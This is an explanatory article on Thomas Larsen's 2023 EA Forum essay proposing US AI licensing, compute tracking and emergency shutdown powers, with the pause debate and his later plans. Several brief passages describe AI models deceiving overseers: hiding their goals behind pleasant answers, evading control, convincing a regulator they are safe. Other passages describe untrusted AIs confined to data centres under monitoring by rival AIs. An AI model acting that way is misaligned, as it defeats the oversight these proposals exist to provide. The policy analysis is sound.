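# Thomas Larsen's 2023 policy ideas for mitigating AI risk

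## The post, its author and the debate it joined

Thomas Larsen published the essay *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 September 2023. At the time, he headed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a new advocacy group that was drafting AI safety legislation for the US Congress. He starts from the claim that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that the US government should therefore acquire "visibility", the ability to know what AI developers are building and how dangerous it is, and "brakes", the ability to stop a dangerous project. He proposes seven domestic measures and sketches an accompanying international agency.

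The post takes about ten minutes to read. Larsen said at the outset that the opinions were his own and might differ from those of his colleagues at CAIP. He also wrote that he was not advocating a pause in AI development "right now", though he wanted governments to become capable of a long one.

### AI Pause Debate Week

Larsen wrote the essay for an organised debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them count extinction from AI among the most pressing problems. In March 2023, some 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their systems. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism started from this letter in *Debate series* (2023), his announcement of 8 September.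 He doubted that the letter would lead to a pause, but it had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk, and he thought many questions about that strategy were still open.

West recruited eleven participants, who spoke for themselves, not their employers. Most worked at AI safety or AI research organisations; one was an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. The plan was for three essays on the first day and one a day after that, with the participants commenting on each other's work. On the first day, David Manheim described what a pause would involve, Nora Belrose set out its dangers, and Larsen supplied the concrete policy proposal. West hoped for a clearer view of the options, though he did not expect the group to reach a consensus.

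EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, which collects the contributions, lists Larsen's essay with 15 comments and a score of 121, a running balance of readers' votes for and against. Belrose's essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, scored 141 and drew 167 comments, while Manheim's scored 73 and drew 10. Holly Elmore's case for taking AI safety to the general public, published four days later, had the highest score, at 263. Readers received Larsen's proposals fairly warmly but did most of their arguing elsewhere, as one might expect when a list of measures appears beside an essay against the whole idea of a pause. The blogger Scott Alexander closed the debate with a summary on 10 October.

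### From alignment research to legislation

A year earlier Larsen had been working on alignment, the technical side of the same problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In an October 2023 comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government, he described misaligned systems as ones that "advance objectives contrary to their designers' intentions". The worry is that a misaligned system much more capable than people could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.

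Larsen came to the subject through mathematics. According to MATS's profile *Thomas Larsen*, he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, an abstract theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the maths, and he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Larsen worked under John Wentworth in its 31-person summer 2022 cohort and under Nate Soares in its winter 2023 cohort. He then continued his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about how hard alignment will be. According to the Center for AI Policy's biography, *Thomas Larsen*, he also did contract work for OpenAI.

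Larsen began to turn away from technical work between the two cohorts. In November 2022 he, Wasil and Jimenez argued that more alignment researchers should stop doing alignment research and start "buying time", meaning anything that delays the arrival of very powerful AI or makes its developers more careful. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing this and recommended raising the share to 40–60%.

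Their argument depends on the claim, which they thought plausible, that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, a median researcher does more good by delaying dangerous AI by a year than by doing a year of research, because the best researchers also get the extra year. The authors especially wanted extra time shortly before dangerous AI arrives, for example when a test reveals misbehaviour in a model just before its release, and the developer slows down and warns its rivals. By then the field would have more researchers and a better idea of how the dangerous systems work. It could also use AI assistants, which the authors thought might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022.

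All of these ideas assumed short timelines (human-level general AI in perhaps 5 to 15 years) and a hard alignment problem. Larsen considered the strongest argument against the strategy to be that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one take the lead. He answered that the careful companies were probably more than six months ahead, and that measures such as outside audits could extend to newcomers too, especially if "a regulatory regime" later backed those measures.

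That was a passing remark. Larsen and colleagues aimed their plan at AI companies, and admitted that they had little experience with people in AI governance and even less with ideas that involve government. The follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, reflects this focus, and its proposals all rely on persuasion rather than legislation. It recommends explaining the risks to researchers at the leading companies, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, finding flaws in popular alignment proposals, and holding events where safety researchers and developers meet. It also asks companies to adopt safety standards, such as tighter security or a rule against publishing discoveries that would speed up rivals.

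In the September essay, ten months later, Larsen still wanted more time for alignment research, but he now wanted the government to secure it. The open letter in March 2023 and the sudden public interest in AI regulation that year are a plausible reason for the change, though Larsen does not explain it himself in the 2022 posts or the essay.

### The launch of the Center for AI Policy

Larsen (2023) announced CAIP in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* on 28 August, nineteen days before the essay appeared. CAIP's stated aim was to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. Its legislative proposal called for a new federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced AI systems and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms, whether or not they had been negligent. The authority would also keep Congress and the executive branch informed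 about progress at the frontier, and could shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. The announcement therefore already contained most of the September essay's recommendations in shorter form.

CAIP said in its announcement that it expected governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that they could do so only if they had already secured computing resources and learned to understand the risks. It thought other AI governance groups were mostly developing ideas and saving up influence for later. CAIP planned instead to write legislative text and lobby for it immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that the risk of extinction was the reason.

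CAIP had a team of three, with Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer, as well as outside advisers and volunteers. Its first funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving fund with $5 million to distribute in its mid-2023 round. CAIP said it was short of funds from the first day.

A revised version of the announcement on LessWrong, a sister forum with a strong interest in AI risk, has a different tone. It describes the Center for AI Policy's purpose as building government capacity "to safeguard AI development" and no longer mentions the stop button. Olivia Jimenez, one of Larsen's co-authors from 2022, had joined as chief of staff. The group was now looking for a government affairs director and admitted that it needed more experience with advocacy and Washington.

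The reception there was harsher than the one the essay would get. Several readers objected that CAIP's draft definition of a frontier model would cover a great many harmless models. One complained that campaigners for quick regulation rarely mentioned the side effects of their proposals except to play them down, and called this a betrayal of the forum's intellectual standards. Another suspected that the dispute over regulatory detail was really about whether catastrophe from AI was likely enough to justify a powerful regulator.

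### Frontier models, compute and licences

The essay and the responses to it use three further terms throughout. The first, "frontier model", loosely means a model at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023), whose two dozen authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines it more narrowly as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The word "could" matters because a developer often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and sometimes not until long after release, when users find new ways of getting more out of it. A rule that covered only models with proven dangerous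 capabilities would therefore apply too late.

Regulators therefore need something they can measure in advance, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible first threshold, perhaps more than any model had used at the time. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach it.

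Compute also has a practical appeal for regulators. Larsen told the advisory committee that it was the ingredient of powerful AI that was hard to obtain, and that nobody could build such a system without large numbers of advanced chips. He said that the compute used to train advanced systems was growing about 4.2 times a year and that a large training run cost $100 million. Compute is a rough measure of danger, since better data or a better algorithm can produce the same capability with less of it.

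Licensing, the last of the three, means that a developer must get the government's permission before it acts. This lets the government refuse in advance, whereas an ordinary regulator fines a company after a violation. Governments already require such permission for airlines, power stations, medicines and banks. For AI, the requirement could apply to releasing a model or to training one. Anderljung and colleagues saw reasons to cover training too, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before the public does. They compared this to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it can fly in the United States. However, they thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, and they warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

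### Earlier lists of the same ideas

Little in Larsen's list was new, and some of it had been in print for months. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. Muehlhauser (2023) said the ideas were not new even then, and that experts had begun to draft the details of most of them.

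Three of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas correspond to measures Larsen proposed. He wanted the government to track advanced chips and require a licence for assembling large numbers of them, to require a second licence for developing frontier models, and to have the means to shut down large computing clusters quickly, for instance with a power switch not connected to any network. Larsen's counterpart to the last idea is a legal power, which would need some such physical means behind it. Muehlhauser mentioned a regulatory body only as a place to keep confidential incident reports, and his ideas do not include watermarking or whistleblower protection. He left out export controls on chips because the US had already imposed major ones and he saw both advantages and drawbacks in them, though he allowed that they might be a necessary complement to the rest. His list also includes measures that Larsen's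 lacks, such as mandatory incident reporting, information security rules and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety.

The two are most alike in their reasoning. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he cared more about creating the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which was still to come, than about slowing it immediately, and Larsen's whole essay follows the same reasoning. Opposition also appeared early. The economist Tyler Cowen could accept some of the twelve ideas if regulators applied them liberally, but he thought the proposal for security features on chips would lead to "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers.

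*Frontier AI Regulation* overlaps with a different part of Larsen's list. It has a section on giving regulators "visibility", a word Larsen later used, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. It proposes a supervisory authority that could demand information and penalise violations, and discusses licensing at length. Its main building blocks for regulation do not include export controls or chip tracking, and their closest equivalent to an emergency brake is the power to revoke a licence or bar a company from the market. The people behind these documents knew each other's work (Muehlhauser is thanked in the paper for his comments), so the overlap alone is poor evidence that Larsen took any given measure from either source.

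What he did was select from this common stock and arrange the pieces around a single purpose. For visibility he proposed:

- a regulatory body that follows AI development, predicts what models will be able to do and assesses the risks;
- compulsory watermarking and traceability for advanced models;
- protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous development.

For brakes he proposed:

- tighter export controls on AI chips, extended to models such as the A800 and H800;
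- emergency powers for the regulator to shut down dangerous development temporarily;
- tracking of AI hardware inside the United States;
- licensing, so that the government can reject individual dangerous projects.

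## The case for being able to stop AI development

Larsen bases his case for being able to stop AI development on three claims. The first is that there is a significant chance that alignment is difficult. The second is that until somebody has powerful aligned AIs, governments need to prevent anyone from building "catastrophe-capable" systems, meaning ones that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned or misused. The third is that there is a greater than 20% chance that AI will be that capable by 2030.

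The 20% figure refers only to capability. The case for a significant chance of catastrophe also assumes that developers will build such a system before they can align it, and that misalignment in a system that strong would end badly. Larsen says outright that developers are not on track to align AI in time, but he largely takes the rest for granted.

### Testing the three claims

Larsen relied on a chart tweeted by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, for the difficulty of alignment. It gave a simplified picture of how hard AI safety might be, compared with the Apollo moon programme. Larsen read the chart as putting about 40% of the probability on "harder than Apollo". Apollo took around a million person-years, and fewer than a thousand people were working on AI safety, so they would need more than a thousand years to match that effort.

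The chart supports the narrow claim that if people at a leading AI company think the problem might be that hard, even a reader who trusts the companies has some reason to want the ability to stop development. It is much weaker evidence of how hard the problem is, since it is one researcher's rough sketch (Larsen himself wrote of Anthropic's "alleged views"). The headcount comparison also assumes that humans do all the work. Larsen said he was more pessimistic than Anthropic but did not argue for this in the essay.

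Nora Belrose, who wrote the debate's main essay against pausing, drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten, she thought that developers' success in making language models behave, such as getting them to refuse to say racist things, suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Her critics replied that a model might learn to say nice things to the people who control it while keeping different goals, and the participants never resolved the point. Later evidence somewhat weakens Belrose's case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites misbehaviour by recent models, in the laboratory and in ordinary use, as proof that current training does not produce "robustly aligned agents". This misbehaviour shows that the methods are unreliable, but it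 does not show that the problem is close to Apollo in size.

Instead of relying on prevention, some people would rather build aligned AIs that protect everyone else, for example by finding rogue AIs and stopping them. Larsen's main objection is that this plan assumes its builders can align the defensive AIs, which is in doubt. The objection is strong if the defensive AIs have to be as powerful as the ones they fight, but weaker if they can be less powerful and closely guarded, because people can get useful work out of an AI they don't fully trust as long as it can't escape. Larsen's own 2026 plan relies on getting work out of AIs in this way.

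He based the 2030 claim partly on a qualitative judgement that another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could be enough. He also estimated that effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, was growing tenfold a year. He expected it to grow by another factor of a million by 2030, which is six years' growth at that rate. Finally, he cited people in the field. Yoshua Bengio was 90% confident of powerful AI in 5 to 20 years, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it could be a few years away, and OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%. These statements make early arrival credible, but they give little support to the 20% figure, because most of Bengio's range and part of Anthropic's decade fall after 2030.

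In late 2026 the claim looks cautious. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, where Larsen had assumed about 2.5 times. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as he also assumed, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. It would then grow by his factor of a million in a little over four years, reaching it in early 2028. Larsen offered only his judgement on whether a factor of a million is enough.

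Forecasts have moved the same way, though Larsen helped write the two described here. After CAIP he joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The scenario had coding agents taking over in early 2026, which Alexander counts among its successes. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, Larsen and five co-authors expect companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Either forecast makes it hard to put the chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 below one in five. The claim can't be strictly tested, because Larsen never said how to recognise such a system.

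### Why a short pause would do little

Larsen calls a ban on training or deploying the largest models "a shallow intervention", though someone who accepts all three claims might want AI development to stop immediately. He argues that companies would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the ban, then use all of it for much larger training runs as soon as it ended. This problem is called compute overhang. Astral Codex Ten gives the usual explanation of why it matters, which is that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems, whereas a sudden jump could produce a system far stronger than any they have studied.

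If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate Larsen uses, and a pause does nothing to slow its inputs, then effective compute would jump by a factor of about 3.2 after a six-month pause and by a factor of ten after a year-long one.

Larsen thought a pause of about six months would probably just delay training runs that companies had already scheduled. A one-year pause would probably delay capabilities a little and then lead to a significant jump. He thought a pause would help if it lasted until people were confident in robust safety measures.

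Larsen conceded that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ended, which weakens the argument. However, they would probably not catch up fully to where they would have been without the pause, so some of the delay would last. This is because AI progress feeds on itself. Impressive models attract investment, as when OpenAI could raise money far more easily after GPT-4, and a pause would interrupt this cycle.

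Commenting on Larsen's essay, tlevin pointed out that how much of a pause's effect lasts depends on the supply of chips. If chip production for the next 20 years were already fixed, the jump after a pause would be enormous. It would be much less worrying if the pause led Nvidia to cut research spending and the chip manufacturer TSMC to shelve a factory or two. tlevin had heard that the industry plans far ahead, but expected at least some reduction because so much of its future revenue depended on training large AI systems.

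tlevin's other point is more awkward for any early pause. Safety research may be most productive when AI is close to the danger zone, since researchers then have better AI assistants and can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A pause that adds two quiet years now and removes six months from that later period could do net harm. In 2022 Larsen and his co-authors had wanted extra time just before dangerous AI for much the same reasons. But the jump might also stop short of the danger zone, and in that case the pause would simply be a gain.

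Greg Colbourn thought regulators could avoid the jump altogether by keeping compute limits in place during the pause, then raising them in small steps and testing the models at each one. He also thought that nobody was seriously proposing a pause with a fixed end date any more. By "pause" he meant an indefinite global halt until there was agreement on a solution, which might never come. On that reading, he and Larsen hardly disagree about overhang, since Larsen also rejected any pause that ends with a return to normal.

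Zach Stein-Perlman raised a technical problem that affects both. He pointed out that capabilities would keep rising during a pause, although Larsen's graph showed a flat ceiling. If the government sets the limit in FLOP, the ceiling rises as better algorithms get more out of the same amount of calculation. If it sets the limit in effective compute, it has to keep lowering the permitted number of FLOP. Even then, capabilities rise slowly because developers find better ways of running models after training and have more computers to run them on.

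### Five positions on a pause

Alexander sorted the opinions in the debate into five groups:

- A simple pause, in which companies stop for six months or so. Many participants had signed the open letter that asked for one, but none of them would defend it.
- A surgical pause, which comes just before dangerous AI and lasts no longer than the lead over less careful rivals.
- A regulatory pause, which gives governments time to set up an agency that then controls what developers may build.
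- A total stop.
- No pause.

He put Larsen and David Manheim in the regulatory pause category. The label fits Larsen only roughly. He wanted the regulator first and a moratorium when the danger was serious enough. A moratorium that lasts until there are strong arguments for safety could also become a total stop.

Alexander defended this option on the grounds that regulators predictably err on the side of caution. American medicines are mostly safe and reasonably effective, but the approval process is so expensive that few new ones appear and people die waiting. He found the prospect of regulating AI this way depressing if the worst AI could do was produce more spam, but perhaps acceptable if it might destroy the world. He also acknowledged that a superintelligent AI might deliberately convince the regulator that it was safe, or do its damage from inside the test environment before anyone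 had approved it.

Belrose opposed every version of the pause. She expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to train models remotely on hardware abroad, and the least careful researchers to join companies elsewhere, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Safety research would slow down because officials would have to decide whether each project might also advance capabilities. The pause would become harder to enforce as hardware got cheaper. Pressure to lift it quickly would grow as outsiders caught up, and lifting it quickly would cause the sudden jump again. She also thought that a global treaty strong enough to work would involve some degree of global tyranny. Alexander considered this last worry silly, on the grounds that countries usually don't sign global treaties or the treaties don't work.

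Several of the harms Belrose describes come from a pause that only some countries join. Larsen answered that the US was well ahead and the West controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so regulation could start in the US and spread as other countries approached the danger threshold. This answer gets weaker as other countries catch up. Manheim, who had argued with Belrose at length, said afterwards that she had convinced him on one point, that most of the disagreement was about predictions and not values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he is right, the dispute over the pause is largely about Larsen's first claim.

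### An "IAEA for AI" and its falling limit

Larsen agreed that national rules could not be enough in the long run, because people can build dangerous AI anywhere. He sketched an international body that he called the "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. One half of this body would develop safety standards for the member countries, and each country would have its own regulator for its own companies.

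The other half would work on "solving safety". Larsen wanted it to support many lines of research in parallel, since any of them might fail and many involve steps that adding people can't speed up. He suggested a shared experimental project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with theoretical research and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system is safe and so requires a formal definition of "safe". He also listed whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, as a possibly safer route to advanced AI. He thought the hard part would be getting people into the bureaucracy who could tell a promising project from a hopeless one.

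The preventive half would depend on keeping anyone from stockpiling enough unmonitored compute to build a dangerous system. In Larsen's toy graph, the compute available to laboratories grows about fourfold a year, while the amount needed for dangerous AI falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year as algorithms improve. The agency would have to keep its limit on unmonitored compute below this falling threshold.

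The gap between the two curves therefore shrinks by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10 each year. If dangerous AI currently needs 100 times as much compute as the best-equipped laboratory has, the gap closes in two years. The limit has to fall only as fast as the requirement, by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 over five years. Growth in laboratory compute doesn't change that rate, but it puts more owners above the limit each year, and they need monitoring.

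With the sixfold annual efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the gap shrinks by a factor of 24 each year, and a hundredfold gap closes in about 17 months. The limit has to fall by a factor of about 7,800 (6⁵) in five years. A limit that starts at 100,000 chips of a given type would fall to about 1,000 chips after five years at Larsen's rate, and to 13 at the faster rate, few enough to fit in two ordinary AI servers. The sixfold figure is an average across benchmarks, and the requirement for one dangerous capability could fall more slowly. Still, at anything near this rate, the agency soon has to inspect university departments and small firms. Larsen allowed for something like this when he wrote that countries should solve AI safety before an international moratorium became "infeasible to maintain". With faster algorithmic progress, the compute limit gives them considerably less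 time to do so than his graph suggested.

### Plan A

Larsen's 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, covers the international problem in far more detail. He wrote it with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project presented it on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the US and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

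In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, both countries publicly declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. He says they can find 98.5% of the chips. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human minds and set them to work on alignment inside data centres they cannot escape from.

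Plan A keeps much of the 2023 sketch. Each country still regulates its own companies, and the scheme still depends on knowing where the chips are. The moving ceiling is close to what Colbourn proposed in the comments. But Larsen has relaxed his second claim. In 2023 he objected that defensive AIs would first have to be aligned. Plan A has AIs that nobody fully trusts do most of the safety research, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. This also solves the headcount problem in the Apollo comparison, provided the monitoring works.

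Plan A reverses the 2023 proposal's approach to compute. The 2023 agency would have restricted compute ever more tightly as algorithms improved. Under Plan A, governments let compute grow in monitored sites and hold back algorithms. A co-author gives the reasons in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*. Algorithms can leak to secret projects, whereas a government can physically guard chips, and plentiful compute lets developers use methods that are safer but less efficient. He guesses that a well-run ten-year Plan A has a 95% chance of leading to a great future, against 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's guesses about his own team's plan, but the ranking shows how far the group has moved from relying on a compute limit alone.

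The reversal brings back overhang. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought called the extra chips "dry tinder", because companies could switch them to capabilities research as soon as the deal collapsed. To address this, the plan would have the US build its new data centres in Mongolia, while China built its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), Larsen conceded that a version which limited compute instead would be easier to enforce. The rival plans he listed as worth working out include an indefinite halt and a "domestic-first" version, in which the US regulates itself and looks for an international deal later, roughly the order he recommended in 2023.

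He has also become more wary of long pauses. The 2023 moratorium would ideally have lasted until there were strong arguments for safety. The Plan A team gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years, and also worries about hidden chips. *additional research for plan a* gives the team's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the US getting clear evidence. The participants therefore have to make quick use of the time a slowdown gives them.

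The objections have shifted from whether a pause is wise to whether anyone could agree on one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI 2040 plan details how to make compute visible to governments but gives no procedures for deciding what to allow. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off, because the tools inspectors would need to check what a running data centre is doing aren't ready to deploy.

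Larsen's most recent proposal does not require a treaty. On 10 November 2026 his colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, called on frontier companies to start slowing the arrival of more capable AI "as soon as possible". A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how they could do so. A company logs all its computing work, sorts it by purpose and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. The company then moves compute away from capabilities research. In their example, the share for capabilities research drops from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

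Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the fastest phase of AI progress about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same curve, the drop in the example would slow it about two and a half times. This pause would affect the experiments that improve algorithms as well as the largest training runs, unlike the pause he criticised in 2023. But the company would keep its chips and could return them to research whenever it chose. Dean and Larsen also admit that their basic auditing method would fail against a company determined to cheat, and they think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

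## The licensing regulator and the models it would cover

Larsen's 2023 domestic plan centred on a new federal agency, so that companies would not decide the pace of AI development themselves. He wrote that the agency should keep American AI development below "an agreed upon risk threshold". It would also have to prevent anyone from creating smarter-than-human AI until people could make a strong argument that such systems were safe. The burden of proof would therefore fall on developers. Larsen did not say who would agree on the threshold or what would count as a strong argument.

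The agency's main tool would be licensing. Ideally it would license systems according to the harm they could do, but a model's abilities may only show after training, or even after release. Larsen's example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step, which made models better at hard problems after their release. The agency would therefore have to use imperfect proxies, such as training compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the cost of the training run and predictions of the model's capabilities. Larsen wanted the agency to be able to change the criteria itself, because any fixed set would go out of date faster than Congress could amend it.

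Proxies like these also cover harmless systems. Larsen proposed a fast-track application for those systems, which he expected to apply to the vast majority of recommender systems, self-driving software, weather models and image recognition models.

The post gives no numerical thresholds for its criteria and doesn't say how to combine them. A law covering every model that passes any one threshold would be much broader than one covering only models that pass them all. CAIP had published numerical thresholds less than three weeks earlier, and they had been badly received.

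### The dispute over Llama 2

At its launch, CAIP defined frontier AI as any model that met at least one of several criteria. These included training on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. There was also a parameter threshold, which readers quoted as either 70 or 80 billion, and a training cost threshold, apparently about $10 million.

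Critics pointed out that the token criterion alone covered nearly every notable language model of the previous six months, including most of Meta's Llama models. Meta let other developers download and modify Llama 2, and many had done so. A search for its name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results. One critic read the proposal as requiring a government review for each of them. Another objected that 70% on MMLU was roughly the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that GPT-3.5 was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. CAIP had been assuring people that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

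Larsen agreed that probably none of the existing models could cause a catastrophe. He had set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9% because regulating models weaker than one people could already download seemed to have little point. He wanted the threshold that low because, if governments ever halted AI development, someone might continue from the best open model. He also distinguished the models the agency would have legal authority over from those it would actually restrict, and argued that the first group had to be large because nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training.

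This distinction answers the charge that CAIP thought Llama 2 was dangerous, but not the concern about workload. One critic argued that an agency with authority over thousands of models would receive thousands of applications, and would either examine them all and become hated or approve them all with little scrutiny. The critic thought it might even do both, like the Food and Drug Administration.

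In response to criticism, Larsen dropped the token criterion, promised to exempt existing open models, and said CAIP would move to a tiered system in which developers of less capable models would only have to report. He also reworded the reassurance to say that the rules would cover a few technical labs "and people working with their models". A critic replied that the second group was enormous, since people had downloaded the most popular version of Llama 2 more than 500,000 times.

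Another reader thought broad coverage was unavoidable. If a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with current algorithms, and algorithms double in efficiency every year, the same model will take only about 10^24 FLOP after ten years, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. A limit meant to stop that model has to fall just as far, and by then it would affect most people who work with generative AI. The reader suggested that CAIP admit this and write a steadily falling limit into the bill. By this reasoning, if Larsen's premises are right, the promise to leave nearly everyone alone could hold for only a few years.

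### Could anyone trust the agency?

In the post, Larsen raised and briefly answered several objections to the agency. One was that the US government is bad at safety standards. He replied that federal rules had made cars much safer and that the agency could draw on experts from industry and academia. The comparison with cars is limited because car regulators could learn from a huge number of crashes, whereas Larsen's agency would have to get its decisions right before the first catastrophe.

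He also worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. He proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules, a requirement that the agency's head publish any disagreements with its independent licensing judges, and a "public interest" section to call out dangers that the leadership had ignored. These remedies are hard to reconcile with his answer on competence, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. The agency has to choose between keeping its distance from these people and using their expertise.

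Larsen said that Congress could adopt the proposals in pieces and put a smaller version of the agency inside an existing one. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) summarises a bipartisan Senate proposal, dated nine days before the post, that would also have licensed AI developers and required audits. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held workshops on the subject that summer. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, CSET judged that none of the proposals in circulation was yet "shovel-ready" and warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator.

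Larsen did not reply to the objections in the comments on the post. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the policy's value depended almost entirely on how well the regulator could tell safe training runs from dangerous ones. He found the proposal hard to judge because it left so much to the agency, and asked for an example rule, such as a ban on language models above 10^24 FLOP. He suspected that this also explained the dispute over CAIP's definition, since people who expect the agency to approve safe models quickly would see little harm in a broad definition.

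Tom McGrath expected the agency to over-represent either the effective altruism community or the large technology companies. Stein-Perlman saw nothing wrong with over-representing effective altruists, and guessed that even over-representing the companies would be better than no regulation. McGrath answered that the agency would find it much harder to be seen as legitimate if any one group dominated it, and that the effective altruism community was closely entangled with the big AI companies anyway. He also feared that those companies would use the regulator to suppress open-source development.

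A commenter called Larks worried about concentrated power even in an honest agency. Officials might write their politics into the definition of safety, for example through their view of what makes an output "toxic", and then only firms that shared the government's ideology could run large models. Conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent this, because officials could do it without any financial interest. I think this is the most serious objection, and the danger grows as AI becomes more important to the economy, which Larsen expected to happen. Larks allowed that some people would accept this if the alternative was extinction.

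### The 2024 model bill

CAIP turned the idea into a complete draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), one version of which is dated 11 March 2024. CAIP said the bill corresponded to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. It formally announced the bill on 9 April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jason Green-Lowe was by then CAIP's executive director.

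The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- Low-concern systems, initially those that took less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run, face no restrictions.
- Medium-concern systems are at or above that line. Their developers register a training plan in advance and test the system every month. If it reaches 80% on any of a set of listed benchmarks, they must report this and stop training.
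- High-concern systems have a capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier. They need permits.
- Extremely high-concern systems would get a definition within 12 months of the bill's passage and deployment rules within 30.

The tiers largely deal with the complaint about Llama 2. Meta trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold. Nine days after CAIP's announcement, Meta released Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version would have been over the threshold. It was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should have been higher.

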